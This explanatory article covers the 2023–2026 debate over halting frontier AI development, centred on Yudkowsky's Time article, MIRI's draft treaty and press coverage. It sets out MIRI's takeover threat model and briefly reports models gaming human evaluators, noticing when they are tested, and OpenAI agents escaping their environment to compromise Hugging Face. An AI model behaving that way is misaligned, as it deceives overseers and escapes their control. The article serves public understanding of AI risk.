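# Calls for a global AI shutdown and incremental safety policies among researchers, 2023 to 2026

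## The positions, the groups and the terms

Since 2023, people who work on reducing severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly disagreed over whether governments should stop development of the most powerful systems or make it safer while it continues. In March of that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced as a last resort by air strikes on rogue data centres. Many others in the field worked instead on tests for dangerous abilities, company rules that tie further development to safeguards, and regulation. In the summer of 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies, including several executives, asked the US government to help prepare ways to slow development.

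### What developers build, and why some fear it

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are recorded as numbers called weights. Software sets the weights during a training run by feeding the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusting the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first stage uses the most computing power and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026. In later stages, people or automatic checks score the model's outputs, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By early 2026, building a leading system from scratch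 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and call the total "compute". Compute is an obvious target for law because it depends on expensive hardware that inspectors could in principle count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a worldwide ceiling on compute as a "Compute Pause Button". Such a ceiling is less effective than it was in 2023, because since January 2025 developers have drawn more of their gains from the later stages of training and from letting finished models compute for longer before they answer. A cap on training does not limit how long finished models compute.

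Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. It can fail because developers reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on AI systems' answers made the systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. Alignment can also fail when a model learns the wrong thing from its training examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

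Errors like these do little harm in a game, but some researchers think they would be fatal in a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Problem* makes that case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky founded. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, went from no knowledge of the game to a level above any human player in three days. MIRI sees no reason for general ability to stop at human level, particularly once AI systems design and train their own successors (recursive self-improvement). *The Problem* also argues that a system that can complete long and difficult projects must keep steering towards an outcome when obstacles come up, as a chess program does, whether or not it has anything like human desires.

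MIRI argues that developers have no reliable way to choose that outcome. Training selects for outward behaviour, which does not guarantee that a system will have the intended goals. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, but they ended up with a taste for junk food. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people trying to retrain the system or switch it off. MIRI concludes that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would take what people need to live, and that people could not stop it. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term.

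Other specialists reject one step or another of this argument. Some expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, found that AI systems at that time could not bring about a loss of control, and that models which misbehaved in the laboratory typically failed in basic ways or got caught. Those findings are less reassuring since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

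Much of the dispute is about what anyone can learn from weaker systems. MIRI holds that good behaviour in tests by a model with no real chance of seizing power reveals little about how a model with that chance would behave. It also holds that the first failure could leave no opportunity to correct it. Researchers who work by testing and correcting models expect to learn something from each generation about the next. Models are getting better at telling a test from real use, as the 2026 report also documents, which supports MIRI's view here.

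### Six policies on one scale

*Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025) listed 21 options for members of the effective altruism movement to choose from, ranging from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Denkenberger conceded that no single ordering would make sense to everybody. Six positions are enough to follow the debate since 2023.

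| Policy | What stops | Who decides | What ends the halt | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | Nothing | Each developer | No halt | Courts, under general law |
| Transparency and testing | Nothing automatically | Developers; legislators where reporting is compulsory | No halt | Mostly the companies themselves; some regulators |
| Conditional pause | Work on a model that shows a specified danger | The developer, under a rule written in advance, or a regulator | Safeguards that cover the danger | The company, or a regulator if the rule becomes law |
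| Pacing | Perhaps nothing; the whole frontier moves more slowly | Companies and governments, by agreement | Whatever the agreement provides | Governments, with means of verification that do not yet exist |
| Fixed-term pause | Training above some level | Developers jointly, or governments | A date | Governments, if developers do not comply |
| Indefinite shutdown | Training of the most powerful systems everywhere | A coalition of states | Proof or wide agreement that development is safe | States, by inspection, sanctions and in the last resort force |

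Matthew Barnett defended the position in the first row, but only as a temporary one. Replying to Denkenberger, he said he wanted no special rules yet because existing systems posed risks similar to or smaller than those of smartphones. He expected to favour liability rules once AI agents had become much better.

The incremental position covers the second and third rows. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such measures as still largely voluntary. A responsible scaling policy is a plan of this kind in which the safeguards a company must have before it continues development depend on its models' measured abilities, so it can include a conditional pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the same principle to frontier developers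 as a group. It also notes that earlier calls for a temporary moratorium were not tied to test results. The best known of those was the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

"Pacing" became a separate term in July 2026, when 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for any change of speed at the time. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought that this restraint, and the use of a word other than "pause" or "shutdown", let people sign who would have refused a stronger text. Anthropic had gone further in June.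 SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) describes its proposal for a globally coordinated agreement to pause development temporarily or at least slow it down, which fits two rows of the table.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, all at MIRI, sets out a draft treaty for the position in the last row. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, and members could escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting a violator's project. The restrictions would lapse once alignment researchers had built up a record of success over years and agreed that their methods worked,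 among other conditions, which could take decades. "Indefinite" in this debate therefore means without an end date rather than for ever, and a shutdown differs from a pause with conditions mainly in its reach and in how long its supporters expect it to last.

Advocates of a halt also disagree about what to halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares plans to limit training, a plan to stop making new AI chips, and a plan to rule out only smarter-than-human systems that are both autonomous and general. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, would allow narrow AI for biology and medicine to continue. It says the United States could begin a short pause alone, since most frontier development happens there, but that a long pause would need worldwide enforcement.

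Some people's views fit more than one position. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith supports building the means to restrain AI development internationally, but he would model the restraint on a responsible scaling policy, with rules that apply again at each new level of ability and set out how a project gets permission to proceed. He works at Anthropic, but the views in the piece are his own.

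### Who takes part

MIRI is the main organization calling for a shutdown. It says it spent two decades on technical alignment research, and it now argues that human survival probably requires a long delay. Its best-known representatives are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book together in 2025.

The safety teams inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta work on the models themselves, often before release, and their employers can reorganise or close them. MIRI recounts that OpenAI announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later amid resignations. Jan Leike, who had led the team, accused OpenAI of cutting corners on safety and now works at Anthropic. Company employees disagree about policy. Among the OpenAI signatories Mowshowitz quotes, Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite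 ban, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping.

Outside the companies, nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous behaviour, as does the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Centre for the Governance of AI works on policy. Academics include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. All three have warned that AI could cause human extinction. The campaign groups' proposals overlap with those of the other groups. PauseAI, which began in May 2023, organises protests and lobbies for an international pause until developers can prove their systems are safe, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause AI*. Its core proposals also include liability rules and tests before release, which many incrementalists support.

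No body licenses safety researchers or keeps a register of them, so any statement about what "most" of them think depends on whom one counts. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction, or worse, in moral significance. That definition excludes people who work on fraud or biased software, though they may well call their work AI safety. A survey of people who publish at the big machine-learning conferences reaches thousands, most of whom have never worked on the problem, while a survey at an invitation-only meeting on existential risk reaches a few dozen whom the organisers chose partly because they already worry about it. Company staff are numerous and easy to find, but researchers who think frontier development is indefensible are presumably less likely to take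 jobs at these companies, so a count that relies heavily on staff will tend to understate support for a shutdown. Counting campaigners would have the opposite effect, and many of them are not researchers.

### Risk estimates and policy preferences

Researchers' estimates of the danger are a weak guide to the policies they support, and vice versa, though people often infer one from the other. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a worldwide halt, because governments impose strict controls on nuclear plants for far smaller risks. Soares argues similarly from the range of expert estimates, which he puts at either 2–20% or above 90%. Engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge, he says, would close it at once. On this view, the size of the estimate hardly matters once it passes a few per cent.

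The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite result. As Carlsmith reports, Bostrom considers only people now alive and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives. Every year of delay then costs the lives of those who die waiting. Another year is worth it roughly as long as

yearly fall in the risk from AI > yearly risk from everything else that safe AI would remove.

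The starting level of risk does not affect this rough comparison. Even at 99%, the case for delay depends on how fast the risk falls, and Bostrom favours a delay of a few years at most. Denkenberger made the calculation for civilisation as a whole. If other threats carry a 0.1% chance of ending it each year and AI built today carries a 10% chance, waiting a decade is worthwhile only if it brings the AI risk below 9%. Carlsmith uses the same 0.1%, together with a yearly death rate of 0.75% for individuals, and concludes that waiting would be justified if AI risk fell by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The answer depends mainly on how much safety research a year of delay would make possible. MIRI's pessimism about current methods does not settle this, because slow progress could mean that the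 world needs a very long halt, or that a short one would achieve little.

Policy recommendations also depend on how people expect rivals to act. Carlsmith imagines two countries whose leaders each put the chance of extinction at 50% if their own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both hold back. A leader who expects the rival to rush has reason to rush too, but one who expects the rival to wait has strong reason to wait, since rushing would add 40 percentage points of risk. Two advisers could therefore accept all these numbers and still recommend opposite policies if only one of them trusts the other country to hold back.

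The essay *We're not ready* expresses serious worry about AI but also doubts about several kinds of pause. It argues that a temporary ban on large training runs might lead to a fiercer international race and a burst of much faster progress than would otherwise have happened, if companies could still improve their algorithms and stockpile chips during the ban. Rules with enough loopholes would work as an honour system, in which the developers most concerned about the risks would drop out and leave the work to less concerned ones.

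## March 2023: the Time article and its case for a worldwide halt

### The six-month letter

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Within about two weeks, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March, but Yudkowsky, writing on 29 March, said it was published that day, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) also dates Bengio's signature to 29 March. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

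The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered all the key developers. If the labs did not agree to one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter did not call for a pause on AI development in general. Much of the rest of it proposes new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. People with quite different views of the danger could sign the letter. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, signed it, as did at least three research scientists at DeepMind.

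Yudkowsky did not sign the open letter calling for a six-month moratorium. In Time, he wrote that he respected those who had and that the moratorium would be better than none, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The letter discussed AI that competes with humans at general tasks, but he was worried about what happens once AI is smarter than humans. He also thought six months was far too short. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long. He would have supported a six-month moratorium as part of a plan for survival, but he knew of no such plan.

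### What Yudkowsky demanded

The article contains these demands:

- Stop new large training runs indefinitely and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.
- Shut down all large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI models) and all large training runs.
- Cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the coming years as training algorithms become more efficient.
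- Track every GPU sold.
- Make multinational agreements immediately, so that the banned work does not move elsewhere.
- If intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
- State openly in diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers will accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

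Yudkowsky considered one exception, for systems trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without internet text and not to the point where they talk or plan, but he would have dropped it immediately if it complicated the ban. The article gives no figure for a "large" training run or cluster, names no institution to manage the agreement, and sets no conditions for ending it. MIRI supplied such details in its later draft treaty.

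The falling cap makes a long ban harder to enforce. If, for example, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, regulators would have to halve the cap every year to hold ability constant. After ten years the cap would be about a thousandth of its original level, and inspectors would be looking for much smaller clusters, which are easier to hide and which many more people could afford.

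The passage on the cap circulates in two versions. Posts that quoted the article on the day it appeared have the sentence "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". The copy of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that TRANSCEND Media Service republished on 17 April has only "No exceptions for governments and militaries", as do later reposts. Time therefore probably edited the sentence in those three weeks. The edit does not affect the policy, because Yudkowsky also demands a moratorium without exceptions in both versions, and the sentences on airstrikes and nuclear risk are identical. More importantly, some reposts append notes that Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter on 30 and 31 March in answer to critics, and readers of the magazine's text alone did not see these explanations.

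### The argument for a ban

Yudkowsky recalled in his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that Time gave him one day to write the article. His argument is scattered through the article and depends on five premises.

Yudkowsky thought the danger begins once AI exceeds human ability, and he compared a conflict with a superhuman intelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a very strong chess program. He argued that an AI would not stay confined to computers for long, because laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email them, and an AI could use that service to build artificial life. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement, thought he greatly underestimated the difficulty of designing proteins. Defenders answered that the case did not rest on any particular route, since something smarter than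 people would find a better one. That is a fair answer, but it makes the premise depend on a general claim that greater intelligence wins. One of the same critics also observed that a human dropped into a den of lions does not immediately become its leader. Humans did come to dominate lions once they had numbers, tools and time, so much depends on what an AI could acquire before anyone opposed it.

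Yudkowsky argued that nobody can see the critical thresholds in advance, and he found it imaginable that a lab would cross one without noticing. If he is right, the law has to stop development well short of the danger. He compared further progress to dancing across a minefield in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Supporters of a conditional pause have to reject or at least weaken his premise, because their rule works only if tests find the danger in time.

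Engineers usually learn from failures, but in Yudkowsky's view a failure to control a superhuman system would kill the people who might have learned from it. On LessWrong, a forum closely associated with his writing, one commenter used the same idea to argue against the ban. If people learn only from feedback, the commenter argued, a 30-year halt would teach them almost nothing about controlling advanced AI, while people died waiting for its benefits. Another participant replied that researchers could test systems in virtual worlds, with tripwires that triggered a shutdown. Such tests would require fairly capable systems, and Yudkowsky does not specify in the article what research a halt would still allow.

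Alignment research is far behind AI capabilities. Yudkowsky pointed out that OpenAI openly intended to have a future AI do its alignment work, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all. A LessWrong commenter noted that, by OpenAI's account, GPT-4 was better aligned than GPT-3, which is hard to reconcile with safety falling steadily behind. Another replied that a system can seem aligned until it reaches some level of power. Neither commenter estimated how long the work would take. Yudkowsky based his figure of three decades on a rough analogy with the age of the field, not on an assessment of the remaining problems.

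Yudkowsky argued in 2026 that a halt must be worldwide because one country that kept building AI could endanger everyone. If only Iceland allowed large data centres, he wrote, an AI built there could still kill people in cities that had none. By the same reasoning, shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5% of the victims.

These premises support different parts of the demand. If tests could reveal the thresholds in time, a conditional pause would be enough. If alignment were only six months away, the open letter's pause would be enough. If developers could survive their first serious failure, governments could regulate AI as they regulate aircraft. If a violator could harm only its own region, each country could choose its own rules. Someone who accepts four of the premises may have good reason to prefer a much weaker policy.

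Yudkowsky also gave a reason to stop that did not depend on the risk of extinction. He wrote that developers could not tell whether their systems were conscious and might eventually create minds that should have rights. He thought existing models were probably only imitating talk of self-awareness, but he expected nobody would be able to make even that judgement about GPT-5 if it improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3.

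In the article, Yudkowsky also wrote that many researchers "steeped in these issues" expected superhuman AI to kill everyone under anything like current circumstances. He added that many of those building the systems foresaw a catastrophe but assumed that others would carry on if they quit. He did not say that any of them supported his policy. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who worked on AI objected that people in the field worked on it because they expected great benefits and did not share his predictions. Another participant wrote that they had never met anyone working towards AGI who put the chance of doom above 50%, but often spoke to people at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind who put it between 0.1% and 10%. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that readers could easily overestimate how many researchers "many" referred to.

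### From a ban to an airstrike

A government could accept all five premises and join the ban but still reject a military strike. To support one, it must also believe that diplomacy and sanctions have failed, that its intelligence about the cluster is correct, and that bombing would end the project rather than cause it to continue in secret. It must expect the strike, including any retaliation, to do less harm than the training run. If the target country never joined the agreement, the government also needs a justification for enforcing the ban there.

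Yudkowsky asserted the comparison of harms without working it out. The following is illustrative arithmetic with invented numbers. Suppose a strike is sure to stop the run but has a 10% chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion people. If nobody stops the run, it kills all 8 billion people with probability *p*. The expected deaths are then

strike: 0.10 × 2 billion = 0.2 billion

no strike: *p* × 8 billion

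On deaths alone, the strike is the better choice when *p* is above 0.2 ÷ 8, or 2.5%.

That threshold depends on the strike settling the matter. Let *c* be the chance that someone completes an equally dangerous run despite the strike, either because the bombs fail or because another project carries on. Those who survive the war then face the same danger again. If the two events are independent, the strike is better only when

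8*p* > 0.2 + 7.8*cp*, or *p* > 0.2 ÷ (8 − 7.8*c*).

| Assumption | *c* | Strike preferred when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The strike always works and nobody else carries on | 0% | 2.5% |
| The strike fails half the time | 50% | 4.9% |
| The strike works, but there is an 80% chance that another project carries on | 80% | 11% |
| The strike fails half the time, and there is an 80% chance that another project carries on | 90% | 20% |
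| Another project is certain to carry on | 100% | Never |

The risk of war matters just as much. If the strike always works but has a 50% chance of starting a war that kills 5 billion people, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 31%.

The risk *p* comes only from the run under attack, so it can differ greatly from a person's general probability of doom. Someone might put the total risk from AI at 50% and expect it to come from 50 equally dangerous and independent runs. Each run then carries a risk of about 1.4%, because 1 − 0.5^(1/50) ≈ 0.014, and the first row of the table counts against bombing any single run unless bombing the first would deter the rest. Someone else might put the total risk at only 5% but expect nearly all of it to come from one reckless project that defied a ban, and would therefore have reason to favour the strike.

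Participants on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly argued about the general probability of doom. One wrote that the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put it above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. Others replied that a risk of 10% or 15% would be enough to justify the plan. With the invented numbers above, either side could be right, depending on how likely the strike is to work and how many other projects would continue.

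The value of *c* also explains why Yudkowsky wrote about a "rogue" data centre. In March 2023, several companies were building large models, so destroying one site would have left the others running and *c* would have been close to 100%. *c* could be low only after a ban had closed the other sites.

Counting deaths leaves out considerations on both sides. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and people who give that weight will accept a strike at a much lower *p*. The chance of mistaken intelligence is a reason to require a higher *p*, because a strike on a cluster that does not exist would risk war without preventing anything. A habit of attacking countries on suspicion would also do harm long after the first attack.

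### What the airstrike sentence means

Some readers see the proposal as ordinary treaty enforcement. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a 2026 debate with the AI engineer John Alioto, Shapira argued that any strictly enforced agreement leads to force when somebody breaks it and will not stop. He thought it misleading to call the whole policy a call for violence on the basis of that one case. Shapira described the target as a violator of a treaty that countries had democratically voted for. Alioto objected that this misstated Yudkowsky's position, and on this point he was right, because the article refers to "a country outside the agreement", which includes countries that never signed.

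In notes dated 31 March 2023 that accompany reposts of the Time article, Yudkowsky confirmed that an alliance enforcing the halt should be ready to destroy a data centre that defied it, even if the owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. He accepted that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and he called the policy extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

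A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, rejected the comparison with the Osirak raid, which broke international law and which no treaty had authorised. The commenter knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-signatory that has not attacked first, and pointed out that governments had kept nuclear weapons from spreading as far as experts feared without such a treaty. A LessWrong user added that Israel, India and Pakistan stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and developed nuclear weapons without facing military action. Another user thought that strikes would be legal if all the great powers backed the ban and the UN Security Council supervised its enforcement. That would answer the legal objection, but it requires the United States, China and Russia to agree first, so it would not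 help against a great power that refuses to join.

A more serious accusation is that the sentence licenses private violence. In his note of 30 March, Yudkowsky replied that every law rests on force and that lawful force differs from unlawful force. For example, he thought local rules against new housing were wrong, but he did not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforced them. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* develops the distinction. In a well-functioning state, people can learn the rules and avoid the force behind them, as they avoid prison by paying their taxes. They cannot avoid vigilante violence this way. Yudkowsky also argued that private attacks would fail to stop AI development. If someone ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips, and if a researcher died, somebody else would make a different advance a few months later. On this argument, *c* in the worked example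 would stay near 100%.

Yudkowsky wrote that essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026. Alioto argued that violent rhetoric, including the Time article, had helped create the conditions for the attack, though he did not blame campaigners for the crime. The article discusses intelligence agencies, diplomacy and air forces, which does not support reading it as a call for private violence. Nobody can tell from the sentence about airstrikes whether such blunt talk makes an unstable person more likely to attack someone. One reader of the 2026 essay doubted that state force is always predictable. The reader argued that states sometimes break their own rules, and that people who see no lawful way to protect themselves can be expected to act anyway. The argument about predictable law may not persuade those people, though the argument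 that private attacks would not work still applies to them.

Yudkowsky accepted a risk of nuclear war to stop AI development, but he did not propose using nuclear weapons, although some critics said he wanted to. He ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and other readers thought he preferred nuclear war to AI development. On 31 March he explained that the "risk of nuclear exchange" was the risk that the other country would retaliate against a conventional strike, and that he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. A sympathetic participant on the Effective Altruism Forum had also assumed that enforcement might plausibly extend to nuclear weapons, and withdrew the statement after reading the clarification. In 2026 Yudkowsky gave the example of North Korea, which he credited with around 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an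 unmonitored data centre, he said, the United States and China should warn it to shut the site down and, if diplomacy failed, destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubted that North Korea would answer with a nuclear attack, but he thought the strike should go ahead despite that risk.

Yudkowsky explained his bluntness by citing George Orwell's complaint that euphemism lets brutal policies win support without anyone considering the harm they do. He also thought that vague threats cause wars, and mentions one historical view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's diplomatic language for softness. A country that knew exactly what would provoke a strike could avoid it. Yudkowsky objects to people who quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", words he did not use. The phrase describes the method accurately enough, since an airstrike on a building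 normally involves bombs. But it leaves out the international ban and the fact that the target would be a single datacenter violating it. Without that context, the proposal sounds like a plan to attack the industry as it stood in 2023.

### Would the threat work?

The most detailed objection on the Effective Altruism Forum concerned blackmail between nuclear powers. Its author asked readers to imagine that Xi Jinping gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. The author put the chance of American compliance below 1%, arguing that American leaders would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite further demands. They would probably hide their data centres and speed up the research. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller.

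Defenders replied that Yudkowsky had not proposed a sudden ultimatum from one country. Once the major powers had agreed on a ban, they expected smaller countries to close a forbidden data centre on request, and diplomacy and economic sanctions to come before any attack. The critic had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that if a country with nuclear weapons stayed outside the treaty and resisted every other form of pressure, the alliance would again have to issue an ultimatum. The defenders' reply is good for small states, but this objection makes it much weaker for Russia.

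Commenters also disagreed about precedents. One cited the Osirak raid and Israel's destruction of a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. Another pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia over its conduct at the time.

The critic also questioned whether a world united enough to threaten war would need to do so. Its governments could instead spend trillions on alignment research, or cut a holdout off from chips and the internet. The critic thought most people's estimates of the risk from AI would be substantially lower with such an effort under way, which would weaken the case for a strike. This last step is doubtful, because *p* in the worked example is the risk from the rogue project, and a developer working in secret against the rest of the world is unlikely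 to apply the best safety methods.

Two further objections apply even if the threat would be effective. The critic imagined Uganda training an AI to cure a disease that plagued the country, and then facing bombardment under a treaty it had never signed. The critic thought this would be wrong even if the alliance offered compensation. Yudkowsky's possible exception for biology might cover that case, though he was ready to give up the exception. The second objection is that a hostile AI could exploit the policy by fabricating evidence of a hidden cluster in Russia, provoking the alliance into starting a nuclear war. False claims about weapons similarly preceded the Iraq war.

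Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the proposal. In his note of 31 March he called it a last resort and wrote that he expected everyone to die. He thought that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily was impossible, and that a coalition of nuclear powers willing to strike non-members would be extraordinary but possible.

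## How press, politicians and critics presented the article in 2023

Time ran Yudkowsky's article in its Ideas section. The magazine's contributor page, Time's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes him as a decision theorist who has worked on alignment since 2001 and is "widely regarded as a founder of the field". That is fair as history, but a founder does not necessarily speak for the people who join later, and the page doesn't show how many of them agreed with him. A profile from later the same year, Time's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), makes his position look more personal. It describes how he announced on 1 April 2022 that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity", put humanity's chance of survival at 0%, and then began telling people not to build the AI systems he feared at all.

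Other outlets had to explain the article to readers who had mostly never heard of him. Whether the public could have mistaken his demand for the field's depends partly on what those outlets called him, whether they presented the view as his alone, and whether they quoted any researcher who disagreed.

### What reporters called him

The trade press described Yudkowsky generously. Data Center Dynamics called him a "leading" AI safety researcher. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* omitted "safety" and introduced him as a leading researcher in AI as a whole. The Daily Hodl, a cryptocurrency news site, called him an "AI research pioneer" in *Everyone on Earth Will Die Unless Major AI Changes Are Implemented* (2023). Futurism called him a "machine learning researcher", which suggests someone who trains models for a living, though Yudkowsky was known for theory and for his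 writing.

General news organisations were more restrained. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* called Yudkowsky a "decision theorist", as Time had. Bhaimiya's Business Insider story, *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology for over 20 years…*, called him an "AI researcher". Bloomberg's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Are Gaining Traction in Silicon Valley* (July 2023) was the least flattering. It called him a "controversial AI theorist", placed him on the fringe of the industry's most extreme commentators, and compared his predictions to the prophecy that the world would end in 2012.

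A reader could therefore have seen the same man described as a pioneer in April and a crank in July. No one licenses safety researchers, so editors had no official title to look up. "Expert" is probably the most misleading of the common labels, because it implies that he knows the field without indicating whether other experts agreed with his conclusion.

Press outlets differed in how they presented praise for Yudkowsky from a rival, Sam Altman. Altman had tweeted in February that Yudkowsky got many people at the leading companies interested in AGI, and that he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Data Center Dynamics quoted this as a credential. Bhaimiya reported that Ellen Huet, a Bloomberg journalist, suspected Altman was teasing Yudkowsky, the man who most feared AGI, for having hastened it.

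### Whose view, and who answered it

Yudkowsky had attributed the expectation of extinction to "many researchers", himself included, but the policy only to himself. Bhaimiya and Fox News quoted his sentence about many researchers without adding evidence for it. Futurism said he had "the receipts" and pointed to a survey in which a number of experts expressed deep concern about existential risk. Deep concern is much weaker than expecting everyone to die, and neither implies support for a worldwide ban. Futurism did make clear that the proposed ban was Yudkowsky's.

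Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* presented both the prediction and the policy as Yudkowsky's alone, and its reporter attacked them at length. The reporter objected on practical grounds that China and the United States were the countries most likely to be building such systems, that either would respond to an air raid with war, and that real people would die to stop a hypothetical hostile AI. The reporter also wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to "threaten to nuke" countries that continued the research, which he had not proposed, and described his cap on computing power as a cap on "power draw", which is electricity use.

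Solana's *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, in the newsletter Pirate Wires, blamed a wider group of people. It traced the belief in imminent doom to the "rationalist" community of the San Francisco Bay Area, with Yudkowsky as its "beloved nerd king". Solana acknowledged that people worried about AI safety had historically avoided calls for violence. He complained that thoughtful people in technology, including most industry leaders, had not objected to this one because fear of AI had become a way to look intelligent. He gave one example of the trend. He also wrote that he would like far more transparency from the companies building AI, but did not mention that many safety researchers wanted the same thing.

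| Account | Label | Who expects extinction | Airstrikes mentioned | Researcher quoted against a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice | AI theorist | Yudkowsky | Yes | None; the reporter argues against it |
| Futurism | Machine learning researcher | Yudkowsky and other experts | Yes | None |
| Data Center Dynamics | Leading AI safety researcher | Yudkowsky | Yes | None |
| Bhaimiya | AI researcher | "Many researchers", in his words | Yes | None |
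| Fox News | Decision theorist | "Many researchers", in his words | No | None |
| Solana | "Nerd king" of the rationalists | A Bay Area subculture | Yes | None; Solana argues against it |
| Bloomberg | Controversial AI theorist | Yudkowsky, apart from a wider concern about AI | No | None; one critic of extinction talk in general |

All the accounts that described the shutdown demand attributed it to Yudkowsky, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that the press presented it as the field's position. Several also mentioned the Future of Life Institute's letter, so an attentive reader could see that Yudkowsky was asking for much more than the six-month pause requested by more than a thousand people. AI Magazine came closest to dropping the attribution. Its headline credited the idea to an AI researcher, but the article opened with "We may have to bomb rogue data centres to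 save humanity" without attributing the statement to anyone.

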